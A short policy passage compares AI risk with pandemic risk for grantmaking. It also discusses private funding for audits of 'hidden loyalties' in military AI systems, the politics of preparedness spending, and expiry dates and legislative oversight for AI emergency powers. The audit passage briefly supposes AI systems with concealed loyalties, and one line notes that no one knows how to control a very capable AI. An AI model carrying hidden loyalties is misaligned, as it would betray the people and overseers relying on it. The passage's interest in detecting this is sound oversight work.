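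Expecting governments to help with AI narrows the gap between AI and pandemics, but AI remains the larger problem unless governments will do more than 76 percent of the work. Pandemics could still be the better choice for a particular grant, because researchers know more about what works against them. DNA screening and wastewater sampling already exist, while nobody yet knows how to keep a very capable AI system under control.

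Private funders are especially well placed to pay for checks on leaders' use of AI. A government is unlikely to fund an independent search for hidden loyalties in its own military systems, and a company that sells those systems has a similar conflict of interest. The work needs lawyers and auditors more than data centres, so a foundation can afford it.

Advocates for pandemic defences have often won attention but not money. The Biden administration proposed $30 billion for preparedness in its main spending bill, and Congress dropped it. A commenter on Soares's essay thought the supporters had enough contacts to get the money onto the agenda but, because they lacked grassroots support, too little power to keep it there when other interests competed. Surveys suggest that many voters would favour such spending if they knew about it, so local campaigns may do more than another briefing for officials.

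Officials can design measures that protect the public even if their superiors mainly want to protect themselves. DNA screening and security that keeps thieves from stealing AI models protect everyone, as London's sewers did, while a backup network reserved for ministers mainly protects ministers. Officials who gain emergency powers over AI could write an expiry date into those powers and give the legislature its own technical staff with access to the same models. These terms will be easiest to get before anyone in office has come to depend on the powers.
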